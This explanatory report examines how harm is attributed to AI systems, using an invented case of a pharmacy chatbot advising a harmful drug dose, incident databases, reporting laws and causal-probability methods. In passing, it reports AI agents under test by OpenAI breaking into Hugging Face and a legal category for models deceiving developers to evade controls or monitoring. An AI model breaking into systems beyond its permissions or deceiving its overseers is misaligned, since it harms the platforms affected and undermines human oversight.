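# Establishing whether an AI system caused a harm when interested parties contest it

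## What has to be shown before a harm is attributed to an AI system

Attributing a harm to an AI system means finding that the system caused the harm or made it more likely. For example, a car on autopilot might hit a pedestrian, hiring software might unfairly reject an applicant, a scanner might miss a tumour, or a chatbot might give dangerous advice. Such events are usually called "AI incidents", but definitions differ on how much must be shown. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, requires only an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry there does not establish that the system caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident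 Governance*, compare these definitions with several others and list the mismatch among the field's unsolved problems.

### Five questions in one claim

The claim that an AI system caused a harm has five parts, and evidence for one part is often no evidence for the next.

1. Was an AI system involved at all?
2. Which system was it, in which version and configuration?
3. What did it output or do?
4. Did that output or action bring about the harm?
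5. Compared with what alternative: no AI, a safer design, a human doing the job, a web search?

In an invented case, a woman of 79 with weak kidneys takes a diabetes medicine. She asks the chatbot on her pharmacy's website how much she may take, without mentioning her kidneys. The pharmacy built the chatbot on another company's language model, a kind of software that generates text. The chatbot answers "3 grams a day". More than 1.5 grams a day is dangerous for her. She takes the dose the chatbot gave for a week and ends up in hospital.

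Her claim could fail on any of the five questions. A human may have been answering the chat that day. If it was software, it matters a great deal which software. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* describes tests in which the quality of the answers ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, and also changed with the language of the question. She may remember "3 grams" when the answer was "3 tablets", and only the stored conversation can settle that. An infection that same week might have put her in hospital at any dose.

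The fifth question is the odd one, because its answer can change while every fact about the event stays the same.

| What she does instead | Dose she takes | Hospital? | Did the chatbot's answer cause the stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nobody and follows the label on the box | 1 g | No | Yes |
| Searches the web and finds the standard adult dose | 2 g | Yes | No |
| Asks a safer chatbot that checks for kidney disease first | 1 g | No | Yes |
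| Asks a pharmacist who has her record | Usually 1 g | Usually not | Probably |

The web search helps the pharmacy's case, but how much it helps depends on how the harm is described. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for non-scientists, says that a causal question must specify both the act and the outcome, and that the outcome may be only the extra part of an injury. If 2 grams would have led to one night in hospital and 3 grams led to ten, the chatbot caused nine of those nights, though not the hospital stay itself.

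Each side can cite research that compares AI systems with the alternatives people really use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them either to one of three chatbots or to whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The people without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly on what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, but weak medical knowledge was not the main problem. They named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, and much of that accuracy was lost in conversations with users.

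Comparing an AI system with a human expert gives equally inconsistent results. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians answered real medication questions better than ChatGPT did, and 97% of those questions concerned a particular patient. On weight-loss surgery, *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found that 17.34% of the experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.36% of the chatbots'. Humans also make the mistake described in the invented case. In one report in *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists*, a doctor lowered a patient's dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but left the old prescription in force. The patient took 5 grams a day and was severely ill until the pharmacy caught the error.

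*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes the alternative in its definition of causation, so that one event *rather than* another causes one outcome rather than another. Both the event and the outcome must have happened, and replacing the event with the alternative must produce the other outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts at their actual values. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. The event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default, which is a benchmark level of well-being.

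Beckers and colleagues give the example of a patient who dies of a brain tumour that a hospital's AI system overlooked. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but a human would probably have caught this tumour. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count. The researchers regard it as a strength that their definition turns this dispute into a disagreement about the default, the outcome with which the death is compared. That seems right, but somebody still has to decide which default applies, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

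When there are more than two options, a counterfactual definition of harm can rank them in a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) apply such a definition to three tuberculosis treatments, two at a time, and find that B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. A party who can choose which two options are compared may therefore be able to determine whether harm is found. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, the average value of their results, which cannot produce such a circle. This helps a doctor decide what to prescribe, but it is less useful to a court, which has to determine what happened to one patient.

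### Counterfactuals, confounders and two kinds of causation

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different, like each alternative in the medicine case. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. Gold and colleagues stress that it is only ever one cause among others. When a pilot crashes a plane, the parents' decision to have a child twenty years earlier is a but-for cause of the crash. The patient's silence about her kidneys may also be a but-for cause of her hospital stay, but that does not rule out the chatbot as another cause. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two campfires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, so the law makes an exception and counts both as causes.

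Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so people infer it, often by comparing groups. These comparisons can mislead when there is a confounder, which affects both the exposure and the harm and so can make them look causally linked. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter for US judges, gives the example of people with grey hair, who die at a higher rate than others because they are older. It also describes an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, at twice the rate of non-drinkers. The difference vanishes when the researcher looks at smokers and non-smokers separately, because about 8% of smokers and about 2% of non-smokers fall ill whether they drink or not.

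When a medical chatbot is blamed for harm, the most obvious alternative explanation is illness itself. People with failing kidneys and many prescriptions have more reason to ask about doses, and they also go to hospital more. A raw comparison of users with non-users could therefore make a perfect chatbot look dangerous. But this objection is easy to raise, and Green and colleagues recall that people trying to undermine the evidence on cigarettes and lung cancer relied on the mere possibility of some unknown confounder. The objection matters only if a plausible confounder could produce the result.

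General causation concerns whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation concerns whether it caused this harm to this person. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This helped to settle the general question, but nobody could tell from it which smokers with lung cancer had got the disease from smoking. Regulators can act on general causation alone, whereas a claimant who sues for damages has to prove specific causation too.

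With AI, the order of difficulty is sometimes reversed. We know that a large overdose poisons people without having to study chatbot users, and a stored conversation may show where the patient got the figure for her dose. When the alleged harm is depression or a lost job, which have many other causes, the problem looks much more like the one with cigarettes.

### Cause, fault and liability

In 1966, three night-watchmen who had been vomiting since drinking tea went to a London hospital. The doctor on duty did not see them and told them, through a nurse, to go home and call their own doctors. One died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The court found that the hospital had fallen below the standard of care but did not hold it liable, because this failure had not caused the death. Even if the hospital had admitted him, the antidote would almost certainly have come too late.

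A company can also cause harm without being at fault. A pharmacy, for example, might test its chatbot with great care and still put a patient in hospital. According to Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe*, a victim in most EU countries must show a harm, a fault, and a causal link between them to win damages. Under strict liability, which applies to makers of defective products, the victim doesn't have to show fault but must still show the causal link. Courts may also cut off liability for remote consequences under the heading of "proximate cause", a misleading name for what Gold and colleagues call a normative question.

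Responsibility is a looser notion that concerns whose job it was to prevent the harm. People tend to assign it to whoever was closest to the event. Botero Arcila cites research showing that US courts often place liability on the "human in the loop", the person who supervises an automated system, even though that person may be unable to take effective control when the system hands it over.

### Who wants which answer

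In the medicine case, the developer of the language model would like the answer to the second question to be the pharmacy's configuration. The pharmacy, as the deployer, would like it to be the model. Both gain if the patient is blamed for not mentioning her kidneys, and she gains if nobody brings that up. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages needs a defendant with money. Insurers can be on either side, since the pharmacy's liability insurer saves money if the chatbot is found not to have caused the harm, while the patient's health insurer may hope to recover the hospital bill. A regulator might welcome a finding that justifies new powers, or fear one that reveals problems with a product it had allowed. Campaigners against AI can cite a death to support their position, as can campaigners for faster adoption if the death turns out to have another cause.

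The familiar danger is that interested parties will deny a real harm. Green and colleagues quote an editor of the *British Medical Journal*, who noted that publicly funded studies found that newer contraceptive pills cause more blood clots, while industry-funded studies found that they don't. But interests can also lead people to attribute harm too readily, and so can habits that involve no dishonesty. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, and people who fall ill search their memories harder for a cause than healthy people do. One study linked mobile phones to brain cancer on the side of the head where patients said they held the phone, yet found no link between phone use and brain tumours overall. A US court saw good reason to doubt the patients' recall.

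Language models used to judge incidents can be too ready to assign blame. *AUDITA* (2026) tested them on simulated incidents whose true causes the researchers had planted. On one set of incidents, the models named a culprit in 100% of runs, even though the neutral prompt explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer.

The experts who write the rules also attract suspicion. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a blog post on the current US judges' manual, calls the law professors Steve Gold and Michael Green, who both co-wrote *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, "aligned with the lawsuit industry". The remark is an opinion, and a but-for test is as useful to a defendant as to a claimant. Still, anyone who appoints an expert to settle a dispute should expect similar remarks.

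### Why an AI system is harder than a faulty brake

After a car crash, an engineer can often examine the actual brake that failed, but an AI system may have no equivalent part to examine.

An AI system can give different answers to the same question. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, therefore uses many repeated runs instead when nobody can reproduce the original run exactly.

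Companies also update models without telling users. By the time a lawyer types the patient's question into the pharmacy's chatbot, the version that answered her may be gone, so a correct answer today proves little about what it told her.

Unlike a brake, which acts directly on a wheel, a chatbot mostly acts through a person, who may leave out facts or ignore its advice. Bean and colleagues observed people doing both. Lawsuits such as the one over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, depend largely on the person's part in what happened.

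Finally, several companies may supply one product. One trains the model, another runs the computers, a third writes the chat software, and the pharmacy adds its own instructions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be scattered among such firms, so no single firm can see them all. Each can blame the others, which *HANSARD* calls the "many-hands defense".

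## What AI incident reports say about cause

Outsiders usually learn of a harm from a news story when the evidence about it is scattered among several companies. Three public collections turn such stories into records. The people who run them do not investigate the events, but each collection has a rule about cause that someone must apply.

### How an event enters a database

Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event, writes a title and a short description, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. One source that supports the essential facts is enough. An AI system must be "implicated" in the alleged harm. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), this means the system must have played an important role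 in the chain of events, but it need not be the sole or main cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

This applies the but-for test to a newspaper article. Suppose the woman in the medicine case tells her local paper that the pharmacy's chatbot recommended 3 grams a day and she ended up in hospital. An editor would very likely decide that the chatbot passes the test, because the article doesn't mention her infection or the dose she would have found on the web. The entry might be titled "Pharmacy Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Excessive Dose, Reportedly Leading to Hospitalization". That title would still be defensible if the infection alone had put her in hospital.

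The cautious adverbs are editorial policy. Atherton and McGregor want editors to keep them until a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding, and they warn that "implicated" doesn't mean anyone has proved a defect. The test does exclude some stories. If a company collects data to train an AI system and leaks it through ordinary security failures, the leak doesn't count, because the AI played no part in it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count either if nobody relied on it. Editors may also reclassify or remove a record when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

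The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applies a stricter standard to the same records. It counts something as AI harm only if it "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the AI Incident Database's page on this scheme, not every incident in its collection qualifies. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the available classification schemes to the whole database, so there is no complete count of the incidents that meet CSET's standard.

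The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with hardly any human involvement. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) reads a summary of each remaining event and classifies it as an incident, where AI led to harm, or a hazard, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the classification given to most of its articles. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if the models classify two of its three articles as hazards.

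The OECD uses a language model to judge from press coverage whether an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to a harm. Language models readily assigned blame in the *AUDITA* tests, which is a reason for concern here, although sorting news stories is a different task. The OECD says it does not verify the accuracy of the articles.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository has the loosest rule of the three. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of events "driven by or relating to" these technologies. Its reviewers are particularly interested in demonstrable harm, but also in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. An event can therefore qualify as a controversy even if nobody claims that the system injured anyone.

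The OECD's definition is the most demanding, because "leads to" requires a cause, while "alleged" and "implicated" require only a claim of one. But the AI Incident Database may be more careful in practice, because a person reads the source and asks whether the harm would have happened but for the AI system. A lawyer who cites an OECD entry as a finding that AI led to a harm would be relying on the wording of a definition, without anyone having checked whether the facts met it.

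### What news reports leave out

Journalists rarely have the system's logs, which an investigator would need to establish what the system did. They also report harms but not the uses that ended well, and without a count of those uses, nobody can tell whether the harms are more frequent than they would have been without the system.

Suppose 50,000 people ask the pharmacy's chatbot about a dose in a year, and one in a thousand patients like them goes to hospital in any given week. About fifty of them will go to hospital within a week of asking, even if every answer was correct, and a newspaper could write a truthful and alarming story about any of them.

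In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with the 4,743 reports attached to them. They found 41 incidents about Tesla crashes, but that number cannot show whether the cars' software is safer or more dangerous than a human driver, because the database does not record the distance driven. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers against using incident counts to compare the safety of products without a defensible measure of exposure.

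News coverage distorts the sample further, because the press reports surprising or controversial events but not harms that nobody has yet learned to describe. Only a small fraction of the reported events reach the database, nearly all of them through articles in English. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect that the number may partly reflect the interests of the few editors who submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told the researchers that he or she stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

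The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD expects later articles to be misclassified as separate events. Evidence about cause tends to arrive much later, in a regulator's findings or a court judgment. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, but for now the monitor mostly records what people believed in the first week.

News coverage can support a good causal analysis if somebody has already investigated the incident. Richards and colleagues mention a study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from technical to organisational, but its author could draw on published reports by official investigators. Most incidents in the database have no such reports.

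### What companies volunteer

The companies involved could fill many of these gaps. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have used a "response" tag, meant for official public statements by the developer or deployer allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this tag, from 48 incidents, and found that only five met the definition. No developer or deployer seemed to have submitted a response directly.

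Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. Some included the company's comments to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed a third party or the user. When people accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said that another firm had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor it. The publisher was disputing whether AI was involved, and the developer was pointing to how the algorithm was configured. Either could have been right, but neither company offered evidence that an outsider could check.

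The five official responses weren't much more informative. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, and another company published one after its security robot collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly deny what had happened and promised to learn from it, but they did not explain what they had learned or would change.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when it was obvious which company to ask. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people, and the responses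 came from the people affected and from politicians.

The strength of that reaction is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In one case, AI-generated nude pictures of pupils reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school. The incident has 21 tagged responses, and state politicians promised a new law, although the police had recovered no images. The allegation may well be true, since some students and staff said they had seen the pictures in private chats, but the number of responses is not evidence for it.

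A company's silence about an accident proves just as little about the cause, because lawyers often advise companies to say nothing whether or not their product was to blame.

### When the law requires a report

Legislators can require companies to report information they won't volunteer. The rules differ in how much a company must believe about an incident's cause before it has to report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who first judges the cause |
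|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link, or its reasonable likelihood, between a high-risk system and a serious incident | The system's provider |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which in most of its forms includes a causal link to harm | The developer of the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of incident as in California | The developer of the model |
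| US crash-reporting order | A system in use shortly before a crash | Nobody |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It must notify the national authority immediately after it has established a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

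- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law
- 10 days for a death, which the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The final deadlines appear to stop a provider from delaying its report by never deciding what caused the harm. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, so a provider that denies its system led to the harm can also deny that there was any serious incident to become aware of. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk and the pharmacy learned that the woman was in hospital. If the pharmacy sincerely blamed the infection, it might see no duty to report.

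This reading is convenient for the provider, but "reasonable likelihood" is a low threshold. A regulator who later saw the stored conversation could well conclude that the pharmacy should have reported, but would first have to hear about the case from somebody else. Providers may also fail to notice a problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

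After reporting an incident, the provider also investigates it and must cooperate with the authorities. It must inform them before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This sensibly protects evidence, but the text refers only to investigations, not to routine updates, which can replace the version in question just as thoroughly. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so missing the tumour would not by itself bring the hospital system under it.

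All this was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties that come with high-risk status. Article 73 will probably have little effect before the new dates, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and there will be hardly any of those until the definition of "high-risk" applies. This would be true even if Article 73 kept its original start date, as a lawyer might argue because it is in a different chapter from the rules that define a high-risk system.

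The Omnibus also changes who receives some of the reports. The EU's AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that serious incident reports about these systems will go to the AI Office. The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has also published a template for those reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report of this break-in but may not require one for future incidents.

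California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm with a stated cause: death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

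The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted this definition. An earlier version had linked reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The medicine case would not fit any category in either state's law, however strong the proof that the chatbot caused the harm.

The developer also makes the first judgement in both states. For the fourth kind of incident, it must decide whether its own model was deceiving it or merely making a mistake. It does not have to decide whether the model harmed anyone.

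### Reporting without a view on cause

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't ask companies to decide whether their software caused a crash before they report it. The version of its 2021 Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025 covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed while a human supervises. It applies to crashes on public roads if such a system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A company must report one of these crashes within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. Companies with automated driving systems must also report less serious crashes once a month.

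A company must report a crash that meets one of these conditions even if another driver caused it, for example by running a red light and hitting a robotaxi that was waiting at a junction. The rule covers systems in use during the 30 seconds before impact because a system can switch itself off, or a driver can grab the wheel, just before the crash. If the rule covered only systems in use at the moment of impact, a company could leave out crashes in which the software had created the danger but was no longer driving.

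As a result, the collection includes many crashes that the software did not cause. It also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because the order doesn't require companies to report the distance driven. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically learn of more crashes than those that depend on customers' complaints, so a manufacturer with better data can look more dangerous. The totals are therefore not a reliable safety ranking, but these problems don't justify letting companies filter the reports, because an investigator can discard an irrelevant crash but can't examine one that nobody reported.

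A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to write. A crash is visible and the car records whether the system was on, but the pharmacy in the example above may never learn that a customer went to hospital. If it did learn of every case, it would have to report all fifty. That might still be worthwhile, and drug regulators already collect reports of suspected side effects without waiting for proof of cause, but someone would have to work out which customers the chatbot had harmed.

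### What the forms ask about cause

The questions an author had to answer limit how useful a report can be. In the consultation notice *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for Article 73. The OECD and CSET have also proposed reporting frameworks, and Sidhu and colleagues compare all three approaches.

| Framework | Questions about cause | Information about the system |
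|---|---|---|
| European Commission | What went wrong, and what the likely cause is, with the definitive root cause left to the final report | Database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
| OECD | Whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted |
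| CSET | Detailed causal categories from the start | Technical documents about the model and its data |

The Commission's open questions suit someone who has only a few days to report, but they let a company answer "unknown" or "user error" in one line. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance will produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The OECD's categories prevent some of that vagueness, but the reporter must choose between labels such as "overreliance" and "human error" before anyone has examined the evidence. In the medicine case, the pharmacy could tick "human error" because the patient didn't mention her kidneys, while the patient, if she filled in the form, could say that the system was a direct cause because it didn't ask about them.

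Sidhu and colleagues designed a template that handles this better. Reporters first describe what the system did or failed to do, with the instruction to "avoid causal explanations", and list suspected contributing factors separately. They must give the model's name and version. For dates and numbers of victims, they state whether the information is known, estimated or unknown. An investigator who later rejects the reporter's theory of the cause could still use the description.

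Their template still has no field for what would probably have happened without the system. The pharmacy could fill in every required field accurately without reporting whether the woman would otherwise have searched the web and taken 2 grams, or followed the label and taken 1 gram.

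## Calculating the probability that one factor caused one outcome

Even if the form had such a field, the pharmacy could only guess what to enter. Comparing users of a product with similar non-users can at least show how likely the product is to have caused a given harm. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and courts use versions of this calculation.

### From two rates to one fraction

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 people who ask the pharmacy's chatbot about a dose and 10,000 comparable people who don't. Within a year, 6 of the users and 4 of the non-users go to hospital after an overdose. A gap that small could easily be due to chance in a real study, so assume these are the true rates.

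The risk ratio is the probability of the harm with the exposure divided by its probability without it:

risk ratio = (6 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (4 ÷ 10,000) = 1.5

The excess fraction is the share of the users' harms that goes beyond what the non-users' rate predicts:

excess fraction = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

The non-users' rate predicts 4 of the users' 6 hospital stays, and the other 2 are the excess.

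The risk ratio and the excess fraction both depend on what the non-users do instead. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) describes choosing this reference condition as the first difficulty in assessing a causal effect. If the non-users asked a pharmacist and only 1 in 10,000 overdosed, the same chatbot would have a risk ratio of 6 and an excess fraction of five sixths.

We can tell each of the six users that there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot put her in hospital only if two assumptions hold, as Tian and Pearl (2000) showed in *Probabilities of Causation*. People who quote such figures rarely state these assumptions. The first is that nothing confounds the comparison, so that the users would have had the non-users' rate if they had not asked the chatbot. The second is that the chatbot never prevents an overdose.

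### Necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that people often run together when they ask whether one thing caused another.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred. It expresses the but-for test as a number, and it is what the woman in hospital wants to know. According to *DADA* (2015), climate scientists can interpret their "fraction of attributable risk" for a weather event as a PN under realistic assumptions.

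The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that someone who was neither exposed nor harmed would have been harmed if exposed. PS matters more to a regulator, who has to decide whether healthy people should use the product.

The two probabilities can differ greatly. In the example, the probability of sufficiency is at most about 0.06%, because only 6 in 10,000 users have an overdose. The pharmacy could truthfully advertise that its chatbot is safe for more than 99.9% of users even if the chatbot was the but-for cause of all six hospital stays.

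### Why the answer is a range

Sorting the 10,000 users by what would happen to each with and without the chatbot shows why the two rates don't determine the probability of necessity. Nearly all would stay out of hospital either way, and a few would go either way. Some would go only because of the chatbot's answer. Others would go without the chatbot but stay out of hospital with it, because it would give them the right dose.

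The six users in hospital are those who would have gone with or without the chatbot plus those who went because of it. If the groups are comparable, four users would have gone to hospital without the chatbot. These are the users who would have gone in either case plus those the chatbot kept out of hospital. This gives two equations with three unknowns, so several answers fit.

| Rescued by the chatbot | In hospital either way | In hospital because of the chatbot | Probability of necessity |
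|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Every row has exactly 6 harms among users and 4 among non-users, so even a study of ten million people would not help anyone choose between the rows.

Tian and Pearl's bounds cover the general case. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the exposure, p₀ is the probability without it, and there is no confounding, then

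(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

The lower bound is 0 if the exposure reduces the risk. Otherwise it equals the excess fraction, here one third. The upper bound is 1 for any harm that is reasonably rare. Dividing by 1 − p₀ instead of p₁ gives the bounds for the probability of sufficiency, which are about 0.02% and 0.06% in the example. Tian and Pearl also proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without adding an assumption or another kind of data.

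The usual added assumption is that the exposure never prevents the harm. This selects the first row of the table and narrows the range to a single value, one third. The assumption may be reasonable for a poison, but people use a medical chatbot because it is supposed to help, and one that gives the correct dose to somebody who would otherwise have guessed wrong violates it. If the chatbot prevents the harm for just one user in 10,000, the probability of necessity reaches one half.

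With the two rates fixed, every overdose that the chatbot prevented means one more that it caused. Evidence that it prevented overdoses therefore raises the probability that it harmed the woman in hospital. Preventing overdoses is still a good reason to keep the chatbot, but it doesn't help the pharmacy against her claim.

Some courts look for a risk ratio above 2, where even the minimum probability of causation exceeds one half. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court decision, explains that causation may still be more likely than not at a lower ratio, such as 1.5, because the calculation gives only a minimum.

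These probabilities apply to a random member of the six about whom we know nothing else. If the stored conversation shows that the chatbot gave one patient the correct dose, the probability for her drops to almost 0. If it shows "3 grams" and she had the box with the right dose in front of her, the probability rises towards 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a formal version of this, using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected to rule out some possibilities and narrow the range.

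### When people choose their own exposure

Confounding sometimes helps with the calculation. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a pain-relieving drug, brought after the death of a Mr A who had chosen to take it. In the manufacturer's randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%, which makes the drug seem nearly harmless. Among patients who decided for themselves whether to take it, 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users, so the drug appeared to protect them.

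Together, the two studies show that the drug killed Mr A. In a group of 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug, the trial's death rate of 14 in 1,000 without the drug implies that 28 would die if nobody took it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths. The two users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 1, whether or not the drug ever saves anybody. When patients had a choice, everyone who was going to die anyway avoided the drug.

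Tian and Pearl say that they contrived these numbers, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound would have dropped from 1 to 0. A lawyer working with real samples could hardly rely on such a calculation alone.

People choose whether to ask a chatbot. A trial that assigns chatbots at random, like the one by Bean and colleagues, measures the average effect on all participants. It doesn't show how often the chatbot caused the harm among people who sought one out and then came to harm. To estimate that, investigators would have to combine the trial with records of ordinary use, which the company usually holds.

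### Harms that come sooner

So far, this section has treated a harm as either happening within the year or not. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, objected that an exposure can also make a harm happen earlier than it otherwise would have, and that the excess fraction leaves out such cases.

Suppose all six users went to hospital by the end of June. Four of them had failing kidneys and would otherwise have gone between September and December, when even the dose on the label would have become too much for them. By the end of the year, there are six hospital stays with the chatbot and there would have been four without it, so the excess fraction is one third. But Höfler describes the courts as defining a cause as something without which the harm would have happened later or not at all. By that definition, the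 chatbot caused all six stays, and the probability of causation is 1.

The gap can be even wider. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* imagines two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Each group then has one death in two people, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is 0, although the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

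Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a lawyer's blog, disputes how much this matters, because epidemiologists can calculate risk ratios for specific periods after the first exposure. That would work for the six users, because by the end of June the count is 6 against 0 and the excess fraction is 1. But it doesn't work in general. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everybody's remaining life in a population where people die at a constant rate. The exposed people then die at twice the normal rate in every period, however short. The calculation for each period therefore gives a probability of causation of one half, even though the exposure shortened every life.

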